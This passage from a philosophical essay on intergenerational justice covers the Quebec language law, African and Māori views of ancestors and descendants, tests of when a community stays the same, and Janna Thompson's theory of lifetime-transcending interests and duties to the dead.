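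De-Shalit's later work gives the living a larger role. In *The Community, the Nation, and Obligations to Future Generations* (2021), he calls the approach "thinking like a nation". Some people strongly believe that their nation is part of their self, and that this self extends into the future. He argues that we harm those people now if we use up resources or cause severe climate change. This avoids the non-identity problem, because the people harmed already exist. But it makes the protection of the unborn depend on how many living people feel this way, and how strongly. It also isn't clear that the harm is to their welfare, since a patriot's concern for her country in 2200 doesn't by itself make its ruin then bad for her.

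### French speakers who do not exist yet

Quebec has a French-speaking majority on a mostly English-speaking continent, and it has tried to ensure that this community will have future members. Its Charter of the French Language, passed in 1977, keeps most children of French-speaking and immigrant parents out of publicly funded English schools and requires larger firms to operate in French. The charter originally also banned most commercial signs in other languages.

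The Montreal philosopher Charles Taylor defends the aim behind such laws in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992). He explains that Quebec's governments want to make French available to anyone who wants it, and also want there to be people in the future who will choose to use it. He says such policies try to create members of the community as well as serve people who already exist. He thinks a liberal society may pursue this goal if it respects those who do not share it and protects fundamental rights. For him, these include free speech and freedom of religion, but not the right to choose the language of a shop sign.

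Jürgen Habermas replied in *Struggles for Recognition in the Democratic Constitutional State* (1994) that we should not try to conserve cultures the way we conserve species. Breeding is enough for a species to survive, but a culture survives because the people who grew up in it are convinced that it is worth continuing. The state can make that possible, Habermas argues, but cannot guarantee it without taking away people's freedom to say yes or no, which they need to make a heritage their own.

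The school law is hard to justify by the interests of future French speakers. A child born in Quebec in 2080 will have a first language with or without it. If she grows up speaking French, she will probably be glad that French survived, and if she grows up speaking English, she will probably be content with that. So we can't use her approval to judge whether the law was better for her.

The case is different for people now living. Suppose each family in a Quebec town values life in a French-speaking town at 5 and gains 2 by sending its own children to an English school, whatever other families do. French survives there only if most families choose French schools. One family's choice hardly affects whether French survives, so each chooses English, and all end up with 2 instead of 5. A law requiring every family to use French schools gives each the outcome it prefers. Habermas's objection has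 little force here, because these families already endorse French and need help only in acting on that together. The law serves a participatory good, and the interest in that good belongs to the families.

The case looks different with other numbers. An immigrant family that places no value on a French-speaking town loses 2 and gets nothing. If the next generation values such a town at only 1, the law makes that generation worse off by its own standards. That generation can repeal the law, and Quebec's legislature can amend its charter, so the law is not the guarantee that Habermas feared. He could still reply that French schools influence what the next generation will value, and so how it will vote. That is true, but English schools also influence both.

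Suppose that nobody in Quebec still cared whether French survived, and that children there would do just as well in English. As with the merger of the two towns, the law would have a point only if Quebec itself had a welfare, or if the existence of a French-speaking society there had impersonal value.

### People who do not identify, and people who arrive

Many people don't think of their nation as part of who they are. In a passage of *After Virtue* that Butt quotes, MacIntyre says that a person is one of the bearers of a tradition whether or not she likes or recognises it. De-Shalit disagrees with communitarians who think membership is fixed by birth. He requires that members be able at any time to examine the community's values, try to change them, or leave and join another community. MacIntyre's view puts burdens on people who never accepted them, perhaps including people whom the community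 has treated badly, while De-Shalit's allows people to escape the positive duties by leaving. He could limit this by saying that leaving takes more than a change of feeling, because someone who still speaks the language, uses the courts and argues about the elections is interacting with the community.

Appeals to forebears exclude more people. A migrant's ancestors did not spill their blood to build the country, and slaveholders forced the ancestors of many black Americans to work for theirs. It would be grotesque to tell the descendants of enslaved people to continue the slaveholders' work out of loyalty. A communitarian can answer that Americans also inherit the long struggle against slavery, and that the conflict between slavery and its opponents is part of their shared history. MacIntyre says that people who find their moral identity in a community need not accept its moral limitations.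 In his view, they start from its particular attachments and search for something more universal, but they cannot leave the particular behind altogether.

De-Shalit's tests include migrants more easily, because neither mentions descent. Someone who arrived last year can take part in the culture and its arguments, while a remote descendant of the founders may not. But moral similarity could exclude a strict religious minority in a secular country, even though its members pay for the same sea wall as everyone else. Von Negenborn observes that de-Shalit draws his examples mainly from Jewish communities, including the early socialist Zionists. A small movement with a common purpose passes the test far more easily than a large state with many religions. And if shared identity is what justifies sacrifice, a divided country can justify the least sacrifice from its citizens, even if its later generations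 will need the most help. De-Shalit himself warns that thinking like a nation can turn into chauvinism.

Values also change. The town might hold a bullfight every midsummer for two centuries, then stop because its people have come to find it cruel. It seems odd to say that this damages the town. If an occupying army had banned the bullfight that same year, against everyone's wishes, many people would say that the ban damaged the town. The bullfight ends in both cases, so the difference must lie in how the change came about. MacIntyre can say that the tradition's own argument led to the change in the first case, and de-Shalit can say that the members used their freedom to criticise. Both could therefore accept that members have an interest in how their values change, without accepting that they have an interest in keeping any particular value.

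### Ancestors and descendants as members

Western communitarians need an argument to include the dead and the unborn in the community, whereas people in many African traditions already count them as members alongside the living. Philosophers who write about African thought usually generalise from a few of its many traditions.

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, in *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984), describes personhood as something human beings acquire by degrees. A child becomes a person through initiation and by taking on obligations within the community, and an elder is a person more fully than a youth. The recently dead remain persons while the living remember them by name. After that they lose their personhood, so the dead fade out of the community as they are forgotten, much as positive duties weaken with distance in de-Shalit's theory. Menkiti's account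 gives the unborn a smaller place in the community than one might expect, because if a newborn is not yet a person, someone not yet conceived is even further from being one. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought Menkiti gave the community too large a role, since individuals can also evaluate its values and reject them.

Kwasi Wiredu, also from Ghana, holds that no duty to the ancestors is more pressing than looking after the land so that posterity receives it in good condition. This resembles Burke's entailed estate, which heirs may not sell, except that ancestors who want their descendants to live well would presumably let them sell a worthless field.

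Kevin Behrens, a South African philosopher, thinks that two ideas in these traditions can be accepted without the religious beliefs around them. One is that the environment is a resource that belongs to all generations in common. The other is that the living should be grateful to their predecessors for preserving it, and should show this by preserving it for their successors. Nyamudo (2026), in *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations*, draws on *ubuntu*, a southern African ethical idea about honouring human dignity and relationships, to argue that future people have dignity because they belong to the community and influence what it does. They can have this influence only through the expectations of the living, as when villagers leave a pasture alone for children they hope to have.

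Māori philosophers start from *whakapapa*, usually translated as genealogy, which places people in layers of descent and connects them to their ancestors and descendants, and also to mountains, rivers and land. Krushil Watene bases responsibilities between generations on such relationships, in which the living act as guardians of what they received. Christine Winter argues that Western theories create some of their own difficulties because they treat people as separate individuals spread along a line of time and leave the non-human world out of justice. The people of the Whanganui River have a saying that they are the river and the river is them. A 2017 New Zealand law gave some of these ideas legal form by recognising the river as a living whole with the rights and duties of a legal person.

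*Whakapapa* offers a way round part of the non-identity problem. A duty can be owed to whoever holds a place in a genealogy, just as a couple can owe their first child a safe home before anyone knows who that child will be. On this view, people who poison a river fail their descendants, whoever they turn out to be. This explains why the poisoning is wrong, but to show that it made anyone worse off, one would have to add that the river or the line of descent has a welfare of its own. Winter, who already counts the non-human world among the subjects of justice, would need to add less than most Western philosophers.

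Parts of the ancestral accounts depend on ancestors still existing. If they do, and the living can please or offend them, they have welfare interests now, and Paine was wrong to call the dead nonentities. Nobody would need a theory of posthumous harm to explain why it is bad for them when their descendants sell the land. Fear of their anger would also give people a strong motive to behave well. Someone who thinks that death is the end has to give up all of these claims.

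She can keep the idea that land belongs to every generation, because people can adopt that rule about property for other reasons. She can also accept that she stands between ancestors and descendants, because human descent is a fact. Kinship with a river is different because it relies on a wider account of where people and rivers came from. Someone for whom the river is an ancestor may feel that a secular version leaves out the reason it matters. Gratitude falls in between. A person can be grateful to a teacher who has died, even if philosophers disagree about whether the person still owes the teacher anything. But gratitude of the kind Behrens describes needs predecessors who preserved something. A generation that inherits a river its grandparents poisoned has little to thank them for, so its reason for cleaning the river would have to be that the river also belongs to later generations.

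## When a community remains the same community

A community can have an interest that lasts for three centuries only if it remains the same community for that long. If a town has a welfare of its own, paying for a sea wall serves that welfare in later centuries only if it is still the same town. Even someone who thinks a community's interest is just the sum of its members' interests needs a rule for deciding who its later members are.

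### A court, a legion and a ship

The most obvious threat to a community's survival is the death of all its members. The Roman jurist Alfenus Varus, consul in 39 BC, addressed this problem in an opinion preserved in the *Digest*, the emperor Justinian's collection of legal writings. Some of the judges in a lawsuit had left after hearing the case, and others had taken their places. Asked whether it was still the same case, Alfenus answered that it would be even if every judge had changed. He argued that a legion remains the same legion when recruits replace the dead, that a people is the same as it was a hundred years ago although nobody from that time is alive, and that a ship is the same ship after so many repairs that no original plank remains. If new parts made a new thing, he added, none of us would be who we were a year ago, because our bodies lose and replace particles every day.

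A lecture summary from the Collège de France connects the opinion to a Greek classification of bodies. A stone is a single body, a ship consists of parts joined together, and a people consists of separate parts that we merely think of as one. Alfenus concludes that a thing stays the same as long as its *species* (a Latin word that can mean appearance or form) does. What this means is fairly clear for a court, which is appointed to decide one lawsuit, or for a legion, which has ranks and a commander, but much less clear for a people. Alfenus gives good reason to think that a community can survive the replacement of all its members, but he doesn't explain what has to stay the same.

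### Constitution, memory and upbringing

In *Politics*, Aristotle asks when a state remains the same state. The question matters when a democracy replaces a tyranny, because the new government may refuse to honour old contracts on the ground that the tyrant made them and the state did not. Living inside one wall isn't enough to make people one state, since someone could build a wall around the whole Peloponnese. Aristotle also considers comparing a state to a river, which stays the same while its water flows away, but he suggests that the comparison may fit the population better. He regards a state as a partnership of citizens in a constitution, so the same citizens can form a new state, just as the same singers can form a tragic chorus and then a comic one. Whether a state is the same therefore depends "chiefly" on whether its constitution is the same.

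He adds that whether the new state should pay the old one's debts is "quite another question". Keeping the two questions apart is helpful. Madison's charge for improvements, for example, falls on whoever benefits from a loan, whether or not they are the same state as the borrower. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, the restored Athenian democracy repaid money that the oligarchs before it had borrowed from Sparta.

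In his 1882 Sorbonne lecture *What is a Nation?*, the French historian Renan rejects race, language, religion and natural frontiers as tests of nationhood. He also rejects shared interests, since a customs union is not a fatherland. For Renan, a nation depends on a common stock of memories and on its people's present wish to go on living together, which he calls "a daily plebiscite". Only the living take part in this plebiscite. It can show whether there is a nation today, but only the memories could make it the same nation as an earlier one.

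The memories Renan appeals to are an awkward basis for calling a community the same one over time, because he also thinks that nations depend on forgetting and even on historical error. He says that every French citizen has to have forgotten the thirteenth-century massacres in the south. People who adopt a false history don't become the nation it describes, just as a man who sincerely seems to remember commanding the British army at Waterloo doesn't become Wellington. The memories must have been passed down from the people they are about, even if they changed on the way.

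The political theorist Alan Patten makes this kind of transmission the test of whether a culture continues. His *Rethinking Culture* (2011) defines a culture as what people share when the same formative context has shaped them. He is answering critics who doubt that anyone can tell the loss of a culture from a change in it without assuming that each culture has a fixed essence. Phillips, in *What Makes Culture Special?*, quotes Patten's description of a culture as "an unbroken chain of intergenerational transmission" and emphasises that the chain holds as long as one generation of members controls how the next is socialised. A review of Patten's book in Inside Story explains that a culture can therefore change radically and still be the same culture, and that a person can belong to more than one.

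De-Shalit's moral similarity can hold between neighbouring generations but fail between distant ones. Patten's test avoids this problem. If each generation brought up the next, the ninth belongs to the same community as the first, even if the two would agree about nothing.

The political theorist William James Booth objected that Patten's account begs the question, but Patten (2013) rejects this charge in *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values*. The account may seem circular because a culture continues if its members bring up the next generation, but we have to know who the members are before we can tell whether they did. This is harmless if we can identify the members at one date in some other way, because we can then trace the line forward from them, as a genealogist does from a married couple.

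Peoples whom a state has absorbed by force pose a more serious problem for the test. Suppose officials send a people's children to distant boarding schools for three generations. The people have lost control of their children's upbringing, so the test seems to imply that the community has weakened or ended, although it may have a very strong claim to redress. One could reply that the community continued in a weaker form through grandparents who taught the language in the holidays. If they couldn't do even that, the survivors may still have claims as individuals, but it is harder to say that the old community still has a claim.

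### Where the tests disagree

Consider what might happen to the wall-building town. It might replace its charter in a revolution, split into two equal and self-governing halves, merge with the town across the river, or fall to invaders who settle there. Or a flood might scatter its people, and two centuries later strangers might find the charter and the plans in an archive, move to the site and resume the wall. The tests give these results:

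| Event | Gradual replacement of members | Same constitution | Memory and consent | Line of upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| Partition | No answer | Both halves qualify if they keep the charter | Two communities with one past | One line becomes two |
| Merger | No answer | Different if the charter is new | One community once people share memories and want to be one | Two lines become one |
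| Conquest and settlement | Same if the settlers are few | Different if the invaders impose their own | A new community once people forget the conquest | Depends on who brings up the children |
| Revival by strangers | Different | Same if they restore the charter | Unclear | Different |

Some of the disagreement arises because the tests are about different things. Renan says that the French nation outlived the monarchy that had built it, which he compares to a body keeping its life and identity after losing its brain and heart. Aristotle could agree and still say that the French state of 1788 had ended. Whether an interest survives then depends on whether it belonged to the nation or the state. If the town's aim of finishing the wall existed only in its charter, a revolution that abolished the charter might end the aim too, but the aim would probably survive if parents had passed it on to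 their children.

Conquest can make the tests give opposite answers. On Renan's account, the Franks who conquered Gaul brought few women with them. Their children had Latin mothers and nurses, and the grandsons of Clovis, the Frankish king, already spoke a Romance language. By the test of upbringing, the conquered absorbed their conquerors. But the Franks supplied the dynasty, the military aristocracy and eventually the country's name, so by the test of constitution the later community continues the Frankish one. Renan thinks the Anglo-Saxons did bring many women to Britain, where their language survived.

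Partition creates a logical problem. The two halves of the town are not the same town as each other, so they can't both be the same town as the original. If they are equal in every relevant way, there is no reason to choose one over the other. Yet if one half had drowned, we would readily say that the old town had survived in the other. It seems odd for the town's survival to depend on whether some of its people drowned across the channel. Derek Parfit considered similar cases about persons and concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. This is quite plausible for communities. The people in both halves can go on caring about the wall, and each half can take on a share of the town's debts, without either being the original town.

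The halves may also become separate communities so slowly that no one can say when it happened. When the French king Philip Augustus took Normandy, he did not take the Channel Islands. Renan says that nobody in the eleventh century could have seen any difference between the two populations, but that after seven hundred years apart they had become strangers.

A revival can also be less of a break than it appears. When Poland had no independent state, Polish parents went on bringing up Polish children, so the line of upbringing was never broken. By contrast, the strangers who find the town's archive can restore every article of the charter, but they have learned from the town's people only through documents. It seems better to say that a new community has taken up an old community's project.

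### Sameness by degrees

Dees says that Americans are not in the same society as the native populations of 1450, and that modern France is not the same society as ancient Gaul. He calls modern Italy "only casually related" to ancient Rome. He treats sameness as a matter of degree and doesn't try to say exactly where one society ends and another begins.

How fast a community changes depends on whether we measure ancestry or upbringing. Suppose newcomers make up a tenth of each generation in the town and marry freely into it. The founders' share of the town's ancestry falls by a tenth each generation, and after seven generations it is below half (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). But if the townspeople bring up the newcomers' children in the town's ways, the continuity of upbringing need not weaken at all.

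If a community remains the same only to a degree, its stake in later benefits may also be a matter of degree. Suppose the town's tie to its future weakens by a tenth per generation, and the town counts later costs and benefits in proportion. The arithmetic is the same as for discounting. The wall is then worth about 3.1 instead of 6, so starting it is still in the town's interest. A gain of 10 that arrives fifty generations later would count for only about 0.05. Such a gain would hardly benefit the town that paid for it, but that is no reason to care less about the people who live then.

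### Three things called humanity

People use "humanity" to mean the biological species, everyone now alive, or the community of all human beings over time. Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, so humanity in that sense cannot hold an interest for a thousand years. The species can last that long, but it may not be what people want to preserve.

In *‘Humanity’* (2024), the philosopher Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but there would be no more science, art or complex language. She also discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which no human generation knows that any earlier one existed. Frick thinks the species survives in this case, but much of what we mean by humanity is lost. Judging continuity by memory and upbringing leads to the same conclusion, since no generation learns anything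 from its predecessors.

Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity would end if everyone lived a wretched life under a permanent world tyranny. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that humanity has welfare interests, because they would want to say that the tyranny was terrible for humanity, which would no longer exist. If the tyranny instead fell after two centuries, humanity would have to come back into existence. It is simpler to treat flourishing as what makes humanity's existence good, a possibility that Finneron-Burns also discusses, than as a condition of its existence.

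### Comte's Great Being

The French philosopher Auguste Comte wanted people to worship humanity in place of God. In his *Catechism of Positive Religion* (1852), he calls humanity the Great Being and includes in it the dead, the living and the unborn. Most of its members are dead, but Comte thinks they live on in the minds and actions of others. Members must contribute to the common life, so he leaves out people who only consume what others produce and includes animals that help people, such as horses and dogs. Seven years after a person's death, priests of his religion would judge whether she had earned a permanent place in the Great Being.

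Comte's Great Being resembles the partnership in science and art that Burke described, with membership limited to those who contribute. It is therefore neither the species nor the sum of all human lives. Someone forced to haul stone for the wall could qualify, even if she hated the project, while a baby who died at a week old probably could not. This makes the Great Being a poor stand-in for humanity in questions about welfare. A famine that killed only people who would never have contributed would not damage the Great Being, though it would plainly be a disaster for human beings. Comte's condition is more useful for identifying who took part in a human achievement.

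### What humanity lacks

Aristotle's test can't be applied to humanity, because humanity has no constitution. Renan's daily plebiscite doesn't apply either, because people can't stop being human and join another community, as they can stop being French. Renan calls humanity the highest ideal reality we can attain and describes nations as notes in its concert, but he doesn't claim that it has common memories as a nation does.

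Upbringing gives humanity a better claim to be a community. Every living person was brought up by people whom others had brought up, in lines that go back further than any nation. But for thousands of years, people in the Americas and people in Europe had almost no influence on how each other's children were raised. They belonged to one species but didn't share the kind of formative context that Patten requires. Trade, migration, schooling and science have since connected most of these lines. If that connection is what makes a community, the human community may be only a few centuries old. Earlier people could still belong to its past, because their separate lines later joined.

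Humanity has no neighbour that could merge with or conquer it, but it could still split. Finneron-Burns notes that if humanity means all human beings collectively, groups living independently on different planets would still make up one humanity. But if two such groups lost contact for ten thousand years, they would be separate communities, even if they were still one species.

### Descendants who differ from us

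The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, defines humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, and thinks our species could change beyond recognition without any catastrophe. Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to. Finneron-Burns disagrees, and would exclude even uploads, computer copies of human minds that preserve the originals' memories, skills and values. She uses Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters to us and what matters from the point of view of the universe to argue that our kinship with our own kind can matter to us even if it doesn't matter from that point of view.

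But kinship may not draw the line where she wants it. Someone whose grandmother became an upload, and who still talked to her every Sunday, might feel closer to her than to any stranger with a human body. Gradual change is even harder to exclude. If people evolve or alter themselves a little in each generation, every child will be of the same kind as the parents who raised it. There may be no first generation that isn't human, even if the last one could not have children with us or understand anything we wrote.

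These descendants would be members of our community by the test of upbringing, however strange they became, but would eventually stop being members by de-Shalit's test of moral similarity. Whether AI systems could be successors in a human project is a separate question, because outsiders can continue a community's project, as the strangers at the sea wall did. Even if distant descendants belonged to our community by upbringing, they could flourish by their own standards while caring about nothing that we value. Their flourishing might be good for the community, if it has a welfare of its own, but it would satisfy none of our concerns.

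## Interests that reach beyond a lifetime

A mason may care a great deal whether anyone will finish her wall after she dies. Janna Thompson bases a theory of justice between generations on individual concerns like this one, and asks what people may expect from those who outlive them. The theory doesn't require a community to have a welfare of its own, or its members to regard it as part of who they are.

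### Thompson's argument

Lifetime-transcending interests reach back before a person's birth or forward past her death. The University of Notre Dame's extracts from Thompson describe many forms of them. A father who hopes that his daughter will do well in adult life has such an interest, although he may live to see it fulfilled. My interest in what happens to my corpse can only concern a time after my death. Someone who wants to learn what her ancestors did, teach children about it and put right a wrong they suffered has an interest in the past. All of these are interests in the sense of things a person is concerned about.

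Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most people have lifetime-transcending interests.
2. Such interests are often central to a meaningful life.
3. They entitle people to make some demands of those who outlive them.
4. A just society protects its members' ability to pursue a meaningful life, whatever they find meaningful.
5. So a just society keeps up practices and institutions through which people can make legitimate demands on their successors and have reason to expect that their successors will meet them.

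Thompson thinks liberals should accept her conclusion because they already accept her premise about what a just society protects. She calls her premise about demands the most controversial, but the two before it are also open to doubt.

### The miser and the collector

Scholars write for readers not yet born, grandparents save for their grandchildren, and people make wills. But some people seem to care about nothing that happens after they die. In a review of Janna Thompson's book *Intergenerational Justice*, Wilhelm (2012) warns that this attitude, if common in consumer societies, threatens the foundation of Thompson's theory.

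Thompson replies that people can have lifetime-transcending interests without knowing it. She discusses two characters who worried the American philosopher Ernest Partridge: a miser who loves money only for the experience of owning it, and a millionaire who buys a great painting to lock it away. Thompson points out that the millionaire would get no satisfaction from this if people did not value the painting as part of an artistic heritage. She adds that misers gloat over money rather than coloured string because their society treats money as a lasting standard of value. Wilhelm finds this convincing and wishes Thompson had given it more space.

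I find it less convincing. The collector needs other people to want to see the painting while he is alive to refuse them. If everyone lost interest in art after he died, he would have lost nothing he cared about. The miser's case is a little stronger, because people accept gold today partly because they expect others to accept it later. If everyone knew that gold would become worthless the day after he died, nobody would want it the day before, or the day before that, and his hoard would lose its value at once. But he depends only on what people expect while he is alive, and their expectation could prove false after his death without harming him. Both men depend on practices that span generations, but people depend on many things they don't value, and by Thompson's own definition an interest is something that a person values and that gives her desires and intentions their point.

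Thompson's other reply is better. She says it would be rash to claim that everyone has lifetime-transcending interests, and observes that not everyone cares about the other goods that liberals protect either. A society can protect freedom of worship even if many of its members never pray. If the theory requires only that many people have such interests, the miser and the collector are not counterexamples. They would still have to respect other people's wills and reputations.

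### Must a meaningful life reach past its end?

Partridge thinks people who care about nothing beyond their own lives are impoverished, and he calls what they lack self-transcendence. *Environmental Ethics* describes the central motive of self-transcendence as a wish to be part of something other than oneself, to improve it, and to value its well-being and endurance for their own sake. This motive leads people into art, teaching, public service and research. People without it are alienated from themselves and their communities, and those who lack it because they are wholly absorbed in themselves are narcissistic.

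However, a person can care about something other than herself that won't outlast her. A hospice nurse might be devoted to patients who will all die before she does, have no plans for posterity, and not mind whether anyone remembers her. She would be neither alienated nor a narcissist, and it would be odd to call her life impoverished. Samuel Scheffler's thought experiments suggest that people rely on later generations more than they realise, but even if that is true of her, her devotion to her patients is not a concern for posterity.

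Thompson can accept the example, because she doesn't claim that a meaningful life requires lifetime-transcending interests. She claims that they are so often central to one that people ought to have a real opportunity to pursue them. An opportunity is real only if the pursuit has a reasonable chance of success, which depends partly on people who are not yet in a position to help or hinder it. Thompson therefore asks what the living may require of those people.

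### Lies about the dead

Thompson's main example is slander. Most people think it wrong to ruin a dead person's reputation with malicious lies. She explains this by considering why living people care about their reputations after death. Slander could hurt their families or expose their ideals and works to ridicule. They also want people whose opinion they respect to appreciate what they did. A woman who thought anybody might lie about her after her death, for profit or amusement, could not pursue long-term aims with confidence. Her society would have failed to support something central to a meaningful life.

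Thompson thinks that survivors must not undermine the dead woman's work by inventing or spreading malicious untruths, but they don't have to share her ideals or continue the work themselves. Honest criticism is still allowed, even if it damages her reputation as much as a lie would.

The appeal to confidence explains why there should be a general rule against slander better than it explains what is wrong with a particular lie. Suppose a historian forges a diary that makes a dead and childless scientist look like a fraud, and nobody ever finds out. The scientist had full confidence in her reputation until she died. People now alive don't lose confidence in theirs, because they believe the diary is real. So the forgery hasn't reduced anyone's ability to pursue a meaningful life. Thompson could answer that the historian cheats, because he relies on the same rule to protect his own name and breaks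 it when it suits him. But that would make the wrong his unfairness to everyone who keeps the rule, and most people would say that he wronged the scientist.

### What people may demand

Thompson says that to judge whether a demand on their successors is legitimate, people should consider which demands they would accept from their own predecessors. I may want my children to keep my religion, but I would not let my great-grandparents decide mine, so I can't demand it of my children. For the same reason, I can't demand that my successors continue my projects.

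Such demands would also be impossible to meet if the projects never ended. Suppose each generation could require all later ones to spend a tenth of their working time on its favourite project. The eleventh generation would have to spend all its time on the first ten projects and would have none left for its own. But if each project took five generations, like the sea wall, a generation would inherit only four unfinished projects and have to spend four-tenths of its time on them, which is a heavy burden but not an impossible one. Thompson's main reason for excluding the demand therefore has to be the liberal one that people are entitled to decide for themselves what is worth pursuing, and a generation that claims this freedom for itself must allow it to the next.

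The mason therefore can't demand that anyone finish the wall, but she can ask for less. Thompson thinks a society should help people pass on their projects to successors who might want them, so the town ought to keep the mason's plans where such successors can find them. Thompson also finds it plausible that people may demand that their successors remember and appreciate sacrifices made for their sake.

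Existing law and custom only partly follow the test. The Blog of the APA's *Is It Moral to Respect the Wishes of the Dead* (2017) notes that the state doesn't enforce a dying man's wish that his wife never remarry, even if she promised. The people who run firms feel no obligation to follow the preferences of dead founders. Yet people have what the same article calls staggering control over their wealth after death, with sums probably in the trillions. Thompson defends inheritance because providing for one's children is an important interest, but she allows a society to limit it for the sake of equality. Her test also suggests that people shouldn't try to dictate for ever how their descendants may use a field, since few would accept such control by their own ancestors.

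Thompson's test faces the difficulty that people would accept different demands from their predecessors. A devout man may be glad that his ancestors settled his religion and would accept their demand that he keep it. Taken literally, the test then allows him to demand the same of his children. Thompson could instead allow only demands that anybody could reasonably accept from predecessors, whatever religion those predecessors had. The devout man would presumably not accept a demand from pagan ancestors that he worship their gods. This version excludes his demand, but it needs a standard of what is reasonable, which the test doesn't supply.

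### Aunt Mabel and the old buildings

In another of Thompson's cases, Aunt Mabel is a fundamentalist Christian who wants a Christian burial with all her organs intact. Her only surviving relative is an atheist who believes that people should donate every usable organ and be cremated without ceremony. But he wants others to respect his own wishes about his body, so he has reason to support a practice in which survivors usually dispose of bodies as the dead requested, and therefore to give Mabel the burial she wanted.

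The case shows that two people can support the same practice for the sake of opposite wishes. It also shows that whether people accept a demand can depend on how broadly it is described. The atheist would reject "Bury me as a Christian" from his predecessors, but he accepts "Do with my body as I asked". The mason could also describe her demand broadly, as "Do with my work as I asked", but Thompson doesn't want to allow that. I think the difference lies in what compliance involves, since a funeral takes a day, while a wall can take up much of the successors' lives. Even so, complying with Mabel's funeral wishes could mean that several strangers die whom her organs could have saved. Thompson says only that survivors should comply "in most circumstances", which leaves room for an exception if the need for organs is desperate.

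A relative who doesn't care what happens to his own body makes no demands about it, so consistency alone can't oblige him to honor anyone else's. Dees's principle of reciprocity has the same problem. Thompson can solve it by appealing to the value of the practice for other people, whose claim to a meaningful life isn't weakened by his indifference.

The city's historic buildings are harder to fit into Thompson's theory. If nobody can demand that successors continue a project, why should the present generation keep maintaining buildings it would rather replace? She answers, as before, that the next generation would lose the chance to value them. Many of its members are already children when the council demolishes the buildings, so the loss falls on particular people who exist whatever the council decides, and the non-identity problem does not arise for them.

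But people lose chances to value things whenever anyone builds. A family that needs a flat now may have a stronger claim than a child who might enjoy a Georgian façade in twenty years. Earlier generations can reasonably ask the council not to destroy lightly what they took trouble to hand on, and to look first for others who would take over the buildings. If nobody will, and the need for housing is real, the test seems to permit demolition, and a generation that cleared slums to build its own houses could hardly object.

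### Can anyone harm the dead?

Many people would say, more simply, that Mabel should be buried as she wished because it would be bad for her if she weren't. Franchitti (2026), in *I Owe It To Her*, notes that people often feel strongly obliged to keep deathbed promises and protect the reputations of those they loved, and that philosophers still disagree about whether such commitments to the dead are real.

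Partridge denies that anyone can harm the dead. *The interests of the dead* sets out his argument that an interest needs somebody to have it, so the dead, who no longer exist, have none. He adds that no later event can change any moment of a completed life. His argument depends on the dead no longer existing, not only on their being unaware of what we do. A man whose wife deceives him may also be unaware of it, but he exists, so we can say whom she is harming.

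The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that interests could be met or defeated after death. He relied on W. D. Ross's distinction between fulfilling a want and satisfying it. A want is fulfilled when what was wanted happens, whereas satisfaction is the feeling a person has when she believes it has happened. If a mason wants a wall finished and others complete it a century after her death, her want is fulfilled, although she can never feel satisfied. On one reading of Feinberg's view, her interest itself survives, and its defeat is what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we have reason to care about people, but not obviously about interests that no longer belong to anybody.

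In 1984, George Pitcher proposed that the victim is the person who was once alive, and Feinberg adopted this view. On this view, if the town abandons the wall, that makes it true that the mason was already badly off while she was building, since she was devoting her life to something that would fail. She isn't harmed in her grave or at the moment work stops. Pitcher compares this to a president whose successor is in office when the world blows up. The explosion makes it true that the earlier president was the second-to-last president during his own term, without changing anything in the past.

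Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* discusses Pitcher's account using the example of Mrs White, whose life centred on a business that failed after her death. Pitcher defines harm roughly as something contrary to a person's interests. The article objects that, on this definition, a teacher couldn't grade fairly, and nobody could end a relationship, without harming someone. I don't think this refutes the account, because a fair but low grade may well harm a student without wronging him. But the account can't then establish by itself what we owe the dead. A man who wanted his wife never to remarry after his death may be harmed if she does, but she is still free to remarry.

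Timing is a more serious problem. Suppose a man enjoys writing a long novel, and an enemy burns the only copy after his funeral. On Pitcher's view, the writer was already harmed during the happy years he spent writing it. Nobody who knew him then would have thought so, and the encyclopedia also raises doubts about whether the account fits how people normally understand such events. Pitcher could answer that they didn't know about the coming fire. We do sometimes revise our judgement of how well a life went when we learn that its central hope was based on a mistake.

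The central question is whether facts beyond a person's experience can affect how well her life goes. Someone who thinks the deceived husband is worse off, even if he never finds out, already accepts that they can, and it is then hard to see why death should change that. A strict hedonist denies that they can, whether the person is alive or dead. But Fred Feldman describes a version of hedonism on which the value of a pleasure can depend on whether the thing it is about is true. On that version, the mason's pleasure at the thought of a finished wall would have been worth less if nobody was going to finish it.

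Joan Callahan sided with Partridge in 1987 and traced the belief that we can harm the dead to our habit of picturing them as they were in life. Luper argues instead that some events after people die are good or bad for them, and that the dead therefore have moral standing. If he is right, a lifetime-transcending interest can also be a welfare interest, at least when it matters enough to the person who has it.

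### Duties that outlast rights

Thompson regards the idea of harming the dead as extremely problematic and builds her theory without it. In her theory, people make demands while they are alive, for reasons that the living can share. The theory therefore requires that people care about what happens after their deaths, but not that they be better off when it turns out as they hoped. Partridge also thinks we should respect the wishes and reputations of the dead, and he defends this by appealing to moral personality and the social contract. A philosopher can therefore deny that anyone can harm the dead without having to ignore their wills.

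The philosopher Meyer, in *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He assumes that the dead either do not exist or have no connection with the living, so nothing we do can affect them. But he argues that a duty can survive the person who had the corresponding right. In his example, a man called Alfred Nobel is dying after an accident in remote mountains. He has told nobody that he wants his fortune to pay for a science prize. He asks his friend Barbara to promise that she will see to it, and she gives her promise before he dies.

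Meyer thinks Barbara must keep her promise to Nobel for two kinds of reason. First, everyone benefits if people can trust promises about what will happen after their deaths, especially as the dead can never check. Second, her promise gave Nobel a right while he lived, and the reasons for that right are also reasons for her duty after his death. Meyer says that without the second kind of reason, Barbara would owe her duty only to other living or future people.

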